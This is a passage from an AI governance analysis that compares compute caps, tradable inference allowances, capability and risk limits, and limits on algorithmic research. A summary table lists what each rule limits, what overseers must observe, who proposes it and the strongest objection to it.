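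The government's method of allocating allowances could even weaken the reward for better algorithms. A company's allocation is the FLOP it uses multiplied by a standard amount of power per FLOP. A company that halves its FLOP with a better algorithm can sell the spare allowances at first, but its later allocations shrink. If it instead buys chips that use half the power per FLOP, it keeps its allocation until the standard becomes stricter, so the scheme favours efficient hardware over efficient algorithms.

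It also leaves training unrestricted. A company might use more computation on training if that gave it a smaller model that was cheaper to run. felipecalerof objects to tradable permits for a different reason. A FLOP used for frontier research may be much more dangerous than one used by a start-up, whereas a tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever a company emits it.

Bornstein and Bedi want efficiency to help small companies compete, and they worry about a few companies controlling the most powerful AI. Someone more worried about dangerous models spreading would see the same result as a drawback.

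| Rule | What it limits | Return on efficiency research | What overseers must observe | Who proposes or uses it | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling compute cap | Training FLOP, less each year | High with a preset schedule; if the cap follows measured progress, lower for the industry but with more reason to hide gains | Training FLOP and the pace of efficiency | Miotti and colleagues | A small error in the rate grows quickly |
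| Limit on effective compute or perplexity | Compute and algorithms together | Only lower costs, but post-training may escape | Each developer's efficiency, or comparable test scores | Pachocki, for perplexity | No reliable common measure |
| Cap and tax on research compute | Experiments and training runs | Experiments cost more and have a ceiling | FLOP used in every research job | felipecalerof | Companies can disguise research as other work |
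| Minimum compute shares | The share left for capabilities | Little compute to find new methods; cheaper inference pays more | The purpose of every computing job | AI Futures Project; disclosure by Dean and Larsen | Most of the delay comes while AI is weaker |
| Age limit on AI used for research | AI research labour | Lower for work that AI automates | Which AI systems help with research | AI Futures Project | Hard to separate AI research from other software work |
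| Capability limit | What a model can do | Only lower costs | Honest tests of internal models | Amodei; Fist and colleagues, as a trigger | Tests may come too late |
| Risk limit | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Positive only if risk stays acceptable | Methods, plans and safeguards | AI Futures Project | Estimates are subjective and open to pressure |
| Developer-wide trigger | Nothing directly; it adds duties | No added reward for staying below a FLOP line | Revenue and research spending | SB 53 and Anthropic, alongside FLOP | Misses small developers with dangerous models |
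| Limits on algorithmic research | The search for efficient methods | No lawful return on prohibited work | Researchers, code and small experiments | Scher and colleagues | High cost to science and openness |
| Tradable inference allowances | Power used to serve customers | Higher for cheap inference, especially efficient chips | Power and FLOP used for inference | Bornstein and Bedi | Leaves training unrestricted |
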